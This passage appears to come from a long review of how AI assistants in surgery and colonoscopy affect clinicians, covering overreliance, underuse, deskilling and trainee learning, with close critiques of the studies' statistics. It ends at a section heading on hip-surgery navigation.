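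But experienced doctors who lean less on advice do not necessarily judge it better. If they move only a little towards every suggestion, they lose less when the advice is bad but also gain less when it is good. Wang and colleagues found automation bias at every level of expertise. In Endo and colleagues' gallbladder experiment, expert surgeons changed their drawings after seeing the AI's markings about as often as beginners did. Seniority may therefore not protect a surgeon from wrong advice.

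### Injury reports from sinus surgery

Some evidence comes from real operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker announced in 2021 that it had added AI. By then, the FDA had received eight reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events.

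The reports describe at least 10 patients injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. Two patients who had strokes are suing and blame the AI. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

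The rise in reports doesn't show that TruDi became more dangerous. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. If surgeons used the system in nine times as many operations, the rate per operation stayed the same. News of one injury may also prompt people to report others. The reports are also incomplete. According to Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, researchers found that the FDA let some device makers file incomplete, inaccurate and late information, which left at least 12,000 adverse events out of the count.

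Even an accurate count couldn't separate AI errors from ordinary navigation errors. TruDi's AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses. A system without AI can also show an instrument in the wrong place, for example when the scan no longer matches the patient's head.

Overreliance depends on what the surgeon would have done without the system, so even proof that the system erred wouldn't establish it. In one of the lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true, the surgeon may have trusted the screen and neglected the anatomy. Or he may have checked everything he could, found nothing wrong, and been just as likely to injure the artery without navigation.

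To tell these apart, investigators would need the camera recording, the system's log and the time of the last accuracy check. They could then show the recording, without the navigation display, to surgeons who don't know how the operation ended. If most of them would have stopped before the injury, the surgeon probably relied on the display too much.

### Ignoring good advice

Surgeons who worry about overreliance can rely too little on a tool instead, and with risk calculators this may well be the more common mistake. In *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, a survey of surgeons and residents at an academic hospital and its affiliates in 2019 and 2020, only 20.8% of surgeons used such calculators most or all of the time.

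Surgeons may use risk calculators to support a view they already hold. In *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, surgeons who already had a clear preference described using the figures to persuade patients or to confirm their own estimates. One said that a surgeon could use them to "stack the deck against surgery". A calculator can't correct a surgeon who uses it this way. A wrong figure that matches the surgeon's view can still do harm, because it makes a mistaken recommendation look objective to the patient.

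The intensive-care doctors in Brennan's experiment also missed much of the algorithm's benefit, and would probably have been more accurate on most complications if they had copied it. They were especially reluctant to lower their risk estimates for death and heart complications, perhaps because missing one of these is much worse than a false alarm. That reluctance may be sensible when deciding how closely to watch a patient, but it makes the estimates less accurate.

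A study of emergency doctors is a more direct test, though it is also flawed. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 doctors in Türkiye 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed air trapped around a lung. In the subtle cases, the doctors answered 339 times that there was no trapped air. The AI then correctly marked the air, and the doctors chose to order a CT scan in 211 of those 339 times (62.2%).

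In the other 128 cases they didn't, which suggests they often ignored good advice. But the researchers asked only about the scan, not whether the doctor now accepted the diagnosis, so some doctors may have believed the AI and seen no need for another image. The AI was also right on all 20 X-rays, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors who followed it would have followed a false alarm.

### Making surgeons check

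Manzey and colleagues argued that hospitals should make cross-checks of navigation compulsory instead of leaving them to the surgeon. To check, a surgeon can touch a landmark that is easy to find on the scan and see whether the crosshair lands on it. A compulsory check would help the 42 surgeons in the survey who did none after the start of the operation. The proposal was based on surgeons' answers to a questionnaire, not on a trial.

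A compulsory check can become a habit that nobody thinks about, much like the logging of readings that Bainbridge described. It would probably work better if the surgeon had to estimate the error in millimetres and say it aloud, because that requires looking. The check also works only when the surgeon can compare the assistant's output with something in the room, such as a crosshair with a visible bone, so it wouldn't work for a predicted 12% risk of complications.

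### Judging before seeing the advice

A surgeon who decides before seeing the assistant's advice has their own answer to compare with it. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding first was one of the methods that reduced overreliance, though the participants were not surgeons.

Results from medicine are less encouraging, although they concern overall accuracy. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions, while others used the AI as they reasoned. Both approaches improved accuracy substantially, and using the AI throughout worked about as well as judging first, sometimes better. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models as a source of second opinions, describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which diagnoses improved whether the AI gave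 the first opinion or the second.

These results don't show whether judging first protects people from wrong advice, because overall accuracy combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Researchers would have to compare the two ways of working separately for each group. The cases where the AI was right matter too, because people who have already committed to an answer may reject correct advice.

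Having surgeons judge before they see the assistant's advice suits decisions made before an operation, such as whether to operate. During surgery, a surgeon can't easily judge first if the display is always on. One option is to keep it off until the surgeon has pointed to the duct. Some of the surgeons interviewed by Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues in *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room* wanted something similar, a display they could switch on from time to time to confirm that they were still in a safe area.

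### Showing uncertainty and giving explanations

Lia and colleagues interviewed ten surgeons, along with trainees, nurses and engineers, about GoNoGoNet, the program that marks safe and dangerous areas during gallbladder removal. One surgeon feared that it could falsely reassure someone who was outside the safe zone and about to injure the bile duct. Another wanted to see markings only when the program was at least 90% confident. Others preferred a yellow zone to mark where they should slow down. These are opinions about possible designs, and the researchers didn't test any of them.

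Hiding uncertain markings removes many of the program's mistakes from the screen, but it leaves blank areas that a surgeon might take to be harmless. A yellow zone avoids this by showing that the program is unsure. Neither design helps when the program is confident and wrong, as it could be in scarred tissue unlike anything in its training data.

Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI outputs most likely to mislead clinicians could reduce automation bias by 41.7%. In their knee study, that would prevent about 0.7 errors per 100 cases. But some of the hidden outputs would have been correct, and if hiding those caused more than 0.7 new errors per 100 cases, clinicians would make more errors overall.

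Explaining the advice may not be enough for a surgeon to spot faulty reasoning. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the harm. Leon's cardiac surgeons could read full written arguments, yet they still changed some of their favourable ratings after seeing the experts' answers.

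### Practising with failures

Surgeons could also learn to recognise when an assistant might be unreliable. Some of the surgeons in Lia's interviews wanted to know how developers had trained and tested the program for this reason. Such general knowledge may not be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review of experiments, mostly outside medicine, that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

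Practice on a simulator would be more specific than a warning. An instructor could shift the scan by a few millimetres without telling the surgeon, let them operate, and then point out which landmarks had revealed the error. Manzey and colleagues called for training to help surgeons notice navigation failures, but their survey didn't test any such training.

As in a wrong-advice trial, the hard part is deciding how often the assistant should fail. Surgeons who see frequent failures in training may come to distrust a system that fails only once in 500 real operations. Instructors could tell surgeons the real failure rate and explain that the training deliberately includes more failures. To see whether the training works, researchers should test surgeons afterwards on new kinds of failure mixed with correct advice. Surgeons who have learned to recognise failures will reject more of the wrong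 advice and still accept the correct advice, while those who have only become more suspicious will reject more of both.

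## Do experienced operators get worse at working unassisted after using an assistant?

The best-known evidence that experienced operators get worse at working unassisted after using an assistant comes from endoscopists, not surgeons. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while looking for growths on the lining. Computer-aided detection programs draw a box around anything on the screen that looks like a growth. Some growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Researchers use the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, as a measure of quality because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

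Colonoscopy is a fair comparison with keyhole surgery because both are routine, hands-on work in which the operator steers by a camera image and has to notice things in it. Colonoscopy is also much easier to study, because endoscopists find an adenoma in about a quarter of patients, whereas a surgeon may go years without injuring a bile duct. But an endoscopist searches for something that may not be there, while a surgeon removing a gallbladder knows the ducts are there and has to work out which is which. Surgeons also learn about the anatomy by pulling and cutting tissue, and a coloured display doesn't do that for them. They may therefore lose less skill than endoscopists, or lose it more slowly.

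### Fewer adenomas at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in November and December 2021. Of the 19 endoscopists, 16 were physicians and three were general surgeons. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. The researchers analysed 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from roughly the three months before AI arrived with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

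| | Before AI arrived, AI absent | After AI arrived, AI off | After AI arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for colonoscopy, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 0.69 times what they had been before (0.53 to 0.89).

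The fall varied between centres and between endoscopists. At one centre the rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, and at another it barely moved, from 21.7% to 20.9%. Leaving out the centre with the largest drop reduces the overall fall to 4.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. This shows how much the result depends on one centre, but it doesn't refute the finding, because removing the most extreme part shrinks any average. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male endoscopists. The published confidence interval treats all the colonoscopies as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if some endoscopists changed much more than others.

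The three general surgeons found adenomas in 27 of 124 patients before AI was introduced and in 10 of 74 afterwards, a fall of 8.3 percentage points. The paper reports a confidence interval of −18.9 to −2.4, which would make the fall statistically significant. However, the upper end calculated from the counts is +2.4, so the minus sign is probably a misprint and the surgeons' results are compatible with no change.

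It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), and the endoscopists found six cancers in the first and eight in the second. But the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer. The gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed this out in a letter to the journal, and Budzyń and colleagues agreed that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

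### The centres never took the AI away

The endoscopists in the study still had AI on some days, although Fortune (2025) and many other accounts say they found fewer abnormalities after having the tools taken away. Their centres were taking part in a trial that assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI by date. The processor switched on automatically on AI days and off on other days, so the 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the second period took place during the same weeks as the 734 assisted ones.

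Specialists have made the same mistake. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, describes a decline after AI was withdrawn that was worst among less experienced endoscopists, although every participant was highly experienced. Even the Polish researchers wrote of reduced performance "following AI withdrawal" when they replied to letters about their study.

Someone who works with AI every other day is in a different position from someone who has lost access to it. They still get plenty of unassisted practice, but may take the days without AI less seriously or keep half expecting its box to appear. The Polish study therefore shows how people perform unassisted while they are still using AI at other times, not how they perform after it is withdrawn.

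### The rate was low with AI on as well

Even with AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. A randomised trial of the same device, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed, the same increase should have raised the endoscopists' rate from 28.4% to about 34% with AI on.

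On AI-off days, detection was about a fifth lower than expected from the earlier period (22.4% instead of 28.4%), and on AI days it was about a quarter lower (25.3% instead of 34%). A change in the patients, or in how quickly the endoscopists worked, would lower both figures in this way. If the endoscopists had made less effort only on AI-off days, detection on AI days would not have fallen.

Deskilling could also lower performance both with and without AI, since an endoscopist using AI still has to bring growths into view and decide how to respond to the boxes it draws. But deskilling would have to harm assisted work about as much as unassisted work, even though the AI points out growths the endoscopist has missed. Alternatively, the endoscopists may have trusted the boxes too much on AI days and, out of habit or poor motivation, put in less effort on other days, without losing any skill.

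Chance may also be part of the explanation. The assisted rate of 25.3% was 3.1 points below the original unassisted rate of 28.4%, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of 1.4, so there may have been no real drop.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that many randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their endoscopists had become worse at working without it. A trial comparing 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it would show a gain, even though both rates are below the endoscopists' rate before they used AI.

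GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of American veterans' hospitals in which the comparison group had no AI to become dependent on. Researchers randomly chose which hospitals got the devices, then compared 42 hospitals that had them with 97 that didn't. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Deskilling in the comparison group can't explain this difference of nearly 5 points. Deskilling may still have exaggerated the benefit in trials elsewhere, but AI evidently can improve experienced endoscopists' detection.

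### Patients, workload and the missing comparison group

In Poland, patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first (median age 59 versus 62), more of them were men (45.4% versus 38.0%), and more had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues point out that having more men and more sedation should have raised the detection rate, yet it fell.

The measured patient differences probably don't explain the result. Age was by far the strongest predictor of adenoma detection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to cause a 6-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in median age suggests. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for the colonoscopy only changed the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69.

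Unmeasured differences between the patients in the two periods are harder to rule out. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres started using AI, Poland suspended its national programme of screening colonoscopies. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of patients in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even though the second figure excludes the first 100 at each centre. Patients who had been waiting a long time may have had less worrying symptoms and fewer adenomas. The endoscopists may not have been busier overall, since the extra patients filled slots left empty by the suspension. The researchers couldn't check whether the endoscopists hurried, because they had no data on how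 long each inspection of the bowel took. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the suspension as a possible source of error.

Centres without AI that went through the same suspension would have shown how much of the fall had other causes. The American study had a comparison group, but although its average across 97 hospitals was steady, the rate at any four of them may still have varied. The study didn't test the endoscopists with the AI off, so it can't show whether they lost skill. Its first author, Jason Dominitz, called that an open question. The veterans' health system has since decided to buy devices for all its hospitals, so it will have no unexposed group for a future test.

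Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain their result, because they looked at only a few months and the skills of such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in that time. This is reasonable, but it also counts against their own explanation that AI eroded those skills, since a few months is probably too short for that too.

The researchers also raise regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the centres that started highest fell most, but it wouldn't normally lower the average of all four unless their overall results that autumn were unusually high by chance.

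### How skills fade, and why operators may not notice

Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to cause more skill decay than earlier automation did. They reason that people get worse at skills they stop using, and research on long gaps in practice suggests that the loss is greater for tasks that require thought than for mainly physical ones. A person can also stop using one part of a skill while continuing with the rest. An autopilot follows fixed rules and hands control back when something unusual happens, but an AI assistant is built to do some of the expert's thinking, such as recognising patterns and predicting outcomes.

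An expert may not notice a decline in their unassisted skills. A surgeon who hasn't operated for a year expects to be rusty, but one who operates successfully every week with an AI assistant gets no such warning. That surgeon may have become worse at choosing a technique, finding landmarks, or moving the camera and tissue to get a better view.

The theory is plausible, but when Macnamara and colleagues published it in 2024, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. They relied on studies of other automation and of people who had stopped practising. Using an assistant could also improve unassisted skill. When an assistant draws a box around a growth that an endoscopist overlooked, the endoscopist gets feedback that might help them spot the next one.

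The Polish study does not fit the theory well. The 19 endoscopists did an average of about 39 of the 734 assisted colonoscopies each. Even if AI was on for all 400 of the early colonoscopies that the researchers excluded, the average would be only about 60. Some endoscopists may also have used AI in screening colonoscopies, but they had all done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers and still did nearly half of their diagnostic ones without AI. By contrast, the pilots who lost mental skills in the study that Macnamara and colleagues describe had spent most of their careers flying with a high degree of automation. It would be surprising if endoscopists lost a fifth of their detection rate after so little disuse.

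Reduced effort could lower detection much faster than loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. They cite a laboratory study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while AI was on, and another in which people looking for breast cancer on mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. If reduced effort explains what happened in Poland, "deskilling" is the wrong word, because the endoscopists could still find the adenomas if they looked properly. The detection rate can't show whether skill or effort fell, because it depends on both.

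In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". In their view, endoscopists who can count on AI to spot growths pay less attention to spotting them and more to other things, such as exposing every fold of the bowel. That would make sense when the AI is on, but not when it is off. The Polish study didn't measure how well the endoscopists exposed the bowel, so it can't show whether they gained anything from such a shift.

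### A Norwegian study that did take the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to a withdrawal test. Thirteen endoscopists, one of them a surgeon, worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

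They counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more, rather than counting adenomas. The six experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this interval. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved while they had AI, and after losing it their detection rate was not significantly different from where it started.

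The experienced endoscopists each did about 180 colonoscopies with AI, several times the average in the Polish study. If AI eroded skill quickly, the decline should have been clearer in this group than in the Polish one. But the result is less reassuring for three reasons.

The detection rate of these six was no higher with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, and people who ignore an assistant are unlikely to become dependent on it. The researchers suggest that some experienced endoscopists were averse to the software, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

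The measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas held steady while the overall detection rate fell, so the missed growths may have been mostly small. The measure could therefore have missed a similar decline in Norway. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian study had no group that never used AI. Among the experienced endoscopists, three found fewer polyps at the end than at the start and three found more. One endoscopist's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%.

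Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. Endoscopists might perform worse unassisted while they are still using AI on other days, then recover once it is permanently removed. That pattern would suggest a change in expectation or effort more than a loss of skill, though people can also relearn a skill by practising it. The experienced endoscopists did about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so a dip in the first 10 or 20 would barely change the average. Analysing those early colonoscopies separately would be an easy way to test the idea, though with six people the result would be imprecise.

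### Three years of alternating in Japan

A Japanese hospital used an arrangement more like the Polish one, and for much longer. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists from 2021 to 2023 at a centre with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. To track performance over time, they kept a running total that rose or fell with each result, so a lasting change in performance would change the slope.

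Detection without AI didn't decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced got better at working without it, and the others stayed about the same. The Polish endoscopists had averaged 28.4%, so this evidence suggests that many of them should have improved.

Three years is also long enough for endoscopists to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, as Pedersen and colleagues point out in criticising the study. That improvement could have hidden a loss of unassisted skill. The study covered only one hospital. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but notes that developers of the AI were on the research team.

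Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found that in the Japanese data, endoscopists working without AI detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those working with it. They suggest that the AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths, and so they miss serious ones. If so, the AI causes omission errors while it is on, regardless of its effect on skill.

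In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in some way that the matching missed. Their percentages and counts need to be reconciled. They give cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but also counts of 31 and 16, and 31 out of 2,356 is only 1.3%. For severely abnormal adenomas, the counts are nearly equal (79 and 72), but the percentages are not (4.6% and 3.0%). If the researchers are right that the matching failed to balance the risk of cancer, it could also have failed to balance changes in patients over the three years, and those might have hidden a decline.

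### What reviews found, and how little of it concerns surgeons

When the Polish study appeared, a commentary in the same journal called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). More than a year later, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* still found direct evidence only in that study. It calls the finding an early signal that trends over time, case mix or season might also explain. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, compares the Polish and Norwegian results and calls the research inconsistent.

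Some reviews present the evidence as more certain. Vaishya and Vaish cite a review by Heudel and colleagues as documenting worse performance after doctors lost AI support, and say that detection declined when endoscopists returned to unaided practice. This appears to be the Polish study again, with the usual mistake about withdrawal. Someone who reads several such reviews could easily mistake repeated citations of one study for findings from several.

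The direct evidence on surgeons in these studies comes from only three general surgeons in Poland and one surgeon in Norway, all doing colonoscopies. None of the studies tested experienced surgeons on an operation before and after a period with an assistant. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence of deskilling in surgery either, though it is a review of clinical reasoning and might have missed research on operating. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether practising surgeons lose skill this way.

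### Working without the assistant on purpose

The usual proposal, borrowed from aviation, is regular practice without the assistant. According to Macnamara and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use their manual skills from time to time on most flights, after a rise in near misses and other signs that those skills were declining. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. For orthopaedic training, Vaishya and Vaish propose case conferences and planning exercises in which trainees form their own view first, then explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. Experienced surgeons could use the same exercises.

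The Polish centres already had something like AI-off days. Nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period were done without AI, far more than anyone is likely to schedule as practice. If the fall in detection was real and AI caused it, AI-off days alone did not prevent it. They might still protect against a slow loss of skill over many years, but they are a poor remedy for lack of effort. Telling endoscopists how they performed on those days might work better, but nobody has compared the two.

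If the assistant works, patients also get worse care when operators practice without it. Suppose AI raises detection by 5 points, as it did in the American study, and an endoscopist switches it off for every tenth patient. About one patient in 200 overall would then have a missed adenoma that AI would have helped to find. If AI is otherwise unavailable for one patient in 100, and practice prevents a 6-point fall in unassisted detection, practice would prevent a missed adenoma in about one patient in 1,700. The benefits of practice would outweigh this harm only if it also made endoscopists better when the AI is on, for example at spotting growths that it misses. That is plausible, but the improvement would need to be about half a percentage point of detection.

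Surgeons can practise unassisted on simulators or recordings without any patient going without help. Patients would also still get help if the display stayed off only until the surgeon had pointed to the duct, and this would give surgeons a moment of unassisted judgement in every operation. Neither method reproduces a whole operation without the assistant, but both exercise recognition, which is probably the skill most at risk.

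### Monitoring unassisted results

Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals track results with and without AI separately. If a hospital saw only its unassisted results fall, it would not know whether its operators had got worse or its patients had changed. A widening gap between assisted and unassisted results is a better warning sign, provided that the same operators do both kinds of procedure and the hospital assigns patients to AI by date or at random. Software upgrades could also widen the gap, so the hospital would need to record when they happen.

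These rates are a crude guide to a single endoscopist's skill. Reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it. With 100 in each period, only a fall of at least about 16 percentage points would be reliably detected. Hospitals can pool results to find a decline across a department, but they can't expect to identify each person who is losing skill.

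Surgical injuries are too rare to show whether a surgeon's unassisted skill has declined. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year, with a bile duct injury in 0.4% of operations, will cause one injury every two and a half years on average. Hospitals would need to score something that occurs in every operation, such as whether the surgeon achieved the critical view of safety before cutting. They could also test surgeons every year on a short set of unmarked video clips, scoring false alarms as well as misses. Surgeons would have to take the first test before they start using the assistant, so that the hospital has a baseline for measuring any decline.

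## Do trainees taught with an assistant learn to operate without it?

A trainee who learns an operation with an assistant may have no unassisted skill to lose, so the concern is whether they ever acquire it. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, the less experienced endoscopists showed no clear gain once the AI was gone, which gives some reason to worry. The AI may have helped them while they used it without teaching them to work unassisted.

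### Why constant help could get in the way of learning

Psychologists who study how people learn movements have long suspected that help can improve practice but harm learning, an idea Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter set out in 1984 as the *guidance hypothesis*. Someone learning to drill bone can see the bone and feel the drill, and may also get outside information, such as a teacher's comment or a crosshair on a screen. This information guides them towards the right movement, so they immediately make fewer mistakes. But they may come to depend on it, or attend to it so closely that they never learn what the bone looks and feels like near a nerve. Their performance then drops when the help is gone.

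Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite tested the guidance hypothesis in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*. The hypothesis predicts that help is good for learning when people use it to reduce errors and bad when they rely on it. Strongly guiding help should therefore do more harm than weaker help, and constant help more than occasional help. Their experiment crossed two forms of feedback with two frequencies, and they presented the results as support for the hypothesis.

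The hypothesis predicts that a trainee who learns to remove gallbladders with the ducts tinted will do well during training, but worse than conventionally trained colleagues once the tint is off. The harm should be limited to what the tint did for the trainee. They would still dissect well, having done all the dissecting themselves, but they might struggle to recognise the ducts. A tint that appeared only when they were about to make a mistake should do less harm than one that was always on.

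Recognising a duct is a judgement rather than a movement, so the hypothesis may not fully apply. Either way, researchers have to compare trainees when they work unassisted, preferably some weeks after training.

### Five practice operations with an automatic stop

Manzey and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2011 with navigated control. They expected students who practised with the automatic stop to be worse at protecting nerves and vessels when working without it. They randomly assigned 21 medical students, none of whom had done a mastoidectomy, to practise on artificial skulls with the system (11 students) or without it (10).

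After a lecture and some time with the drill, every student did one unassisted operation as a baseline. They then did five practice operations on separate days, each lasting about 90 minutes. After each one, the researchers showed the student how the bone they had drilled compared with one that an experienced surgeon considered perfect. Finally, every student did another unassisted operation.

| | Before training | After training |
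|---|---|---|
| Injuries, students who practised without the system | 1 | 0 |
| Injuries, students who practised with it | 2 | 0 |
| Workload, all students (0 to 20) | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Steps of the operation remembered correctly (of 7) | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Questions on the skull's anatomy answered correctly (of 3) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Error in estimating the time remaining | 11.2 min | 2.2 min |

Both groups also worked faster and got better results after training, and neither improved significantly more than the other on any measure. The researchers concluded that having the system early in training doesn't stop students from learning to operate without it.

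### Too few students and too easy a test

Manzey and colleagues recognised that readers might blame this result on the small number of students. They argued that the differences between the groups were all very small, which gave good reason to believe that the system really had no effect on learning, but their own figures don't support this argument.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence because 11 operations gave the students few chances to injure anything. If students trained with the system injured a protected structure in one unassisted operation in ten, 11 of them would still have about a 31% chance of finishing without an injury. With no injuries in 11 operations, the true rate could be as high as about 28%. The expert's ratings of complication risk are also weak evidence. Every student got the best possible rating after training, so the researchers couldn't run a statistical test.

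The final skull was also easy, with the same normal anatomy as the baseline skull and two of the five practice skulls. A student who had learned where the vein usually lies could avoid it without looking closely. In the earlier experiment, the three injuries happened when the vein lay further out than participants were used to. The researchers used skulls with unusual anatomy during practice, when the system protected half the students, but not in the final test.

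The expert's ratings of quality are harder to reconcile with no effect. The interaction (*F* = 3.08, *p* ≈ 0.10) accounted for 14% of the variation in how much students improved, which is conventionally a large effect. The gap in improvement between the groups was about 0.75 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to about 1.7.

Over the two tests combined, the students who practised without the system had significantly better quality ratings. Those who practised with it either started well behind and partly caught up, which would favour the system, or fell behind during training, which would count against it. The *F* values don't show which happened.

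With groups this small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation. The groups hardly differed on the measures of situation awareness, but even a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of up to 0.9 standard deviations in either direction.

The experiment makes severe dependence unlikely, since students who had practised with the stop could complete the operation safely without it, at least on a normal skull. Manzey and colleagues offer plausible reasons. The students did all the drilling themselves and looked directly at the bone. The stop may also have helped them learn by showing them exactly where they had gone too far. The guidance hypothesis would predict little harm from a system that mostly intervenes when the trainee reaches the limit. The researchers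 warn that trainees may rely on the system more in keyhole surgery, where finding the way is harder.

### A map or a set of directions

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon sees the inside of the body through a camera on a rod. The camera often points at an angle to the rod, and turning the rod rotates the picture, so a movement that should go up the screen may go sideways. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants on the Acquisition of Laparoscopic Surgical Spatial Navigation Skills*, Nelson, Kas and colleagues (2025) studied how beginners learn to cope with this. Their 24 participants, aged 18 to 25, used a mouse and keyboard to steer a virtual camera until they could see all of a circle inside a box.

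Eight participants practised without help. Another eight had "passive" help, a second picture that showed the camera and the box from outside. The other eight had "active" directions. Once the target was in view, the screen showed them where to move the mouse and which key to press. In theory, they could follow these directions without looking at the camera picture. The researchers simulated both assistants and built in errors, because real assistants would make some. Everyone trained in four sessions about a week apart, then did 45 trials without help in a fifth.

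The researchers measured how far the camera travelled compared with the ideal path, which scores 1. In the unassisted test, the group trained with the map averaged 1.57 and the group trained with directions averaged 2.75, a significant difference. This fits the guidance hypothesis, since people have to interpret a map but can just follow directions.

But the result doesn't show that directions harmed learning. That would take a comparison with the group that never had help, and neither assisted group differed significantly from it on this measure. A second measure of path length, based on the camera's extension and rotations, averaged 1.78 for the map group, 1.95 for the unaided group and 2.59 for the directions group. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations, the true gap between the directions and unaided groups could be anywhere from 0.2 in favour of directions to 1.5 against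 them.

Nelson and colleagues found no significant reliance on the assistants, only a slight, non-significant decline in the directions group's performance between the last training session and the test. That decline is a poor measure of failure to acquire skill, because someone who does badly even with an assistant can't get much worse without it. On the second measure of path length, the directions group didn't improve significantly even during training, while the other two groups did. The directions may have been bad, and the researchers suggest that the built-in errors may have hurt that group more.

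The researchers called this study a pilot and planned a larger one with a slightly harder task. They would need about 22 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 2.59 and 1.95.

### Navigation in hip surgery

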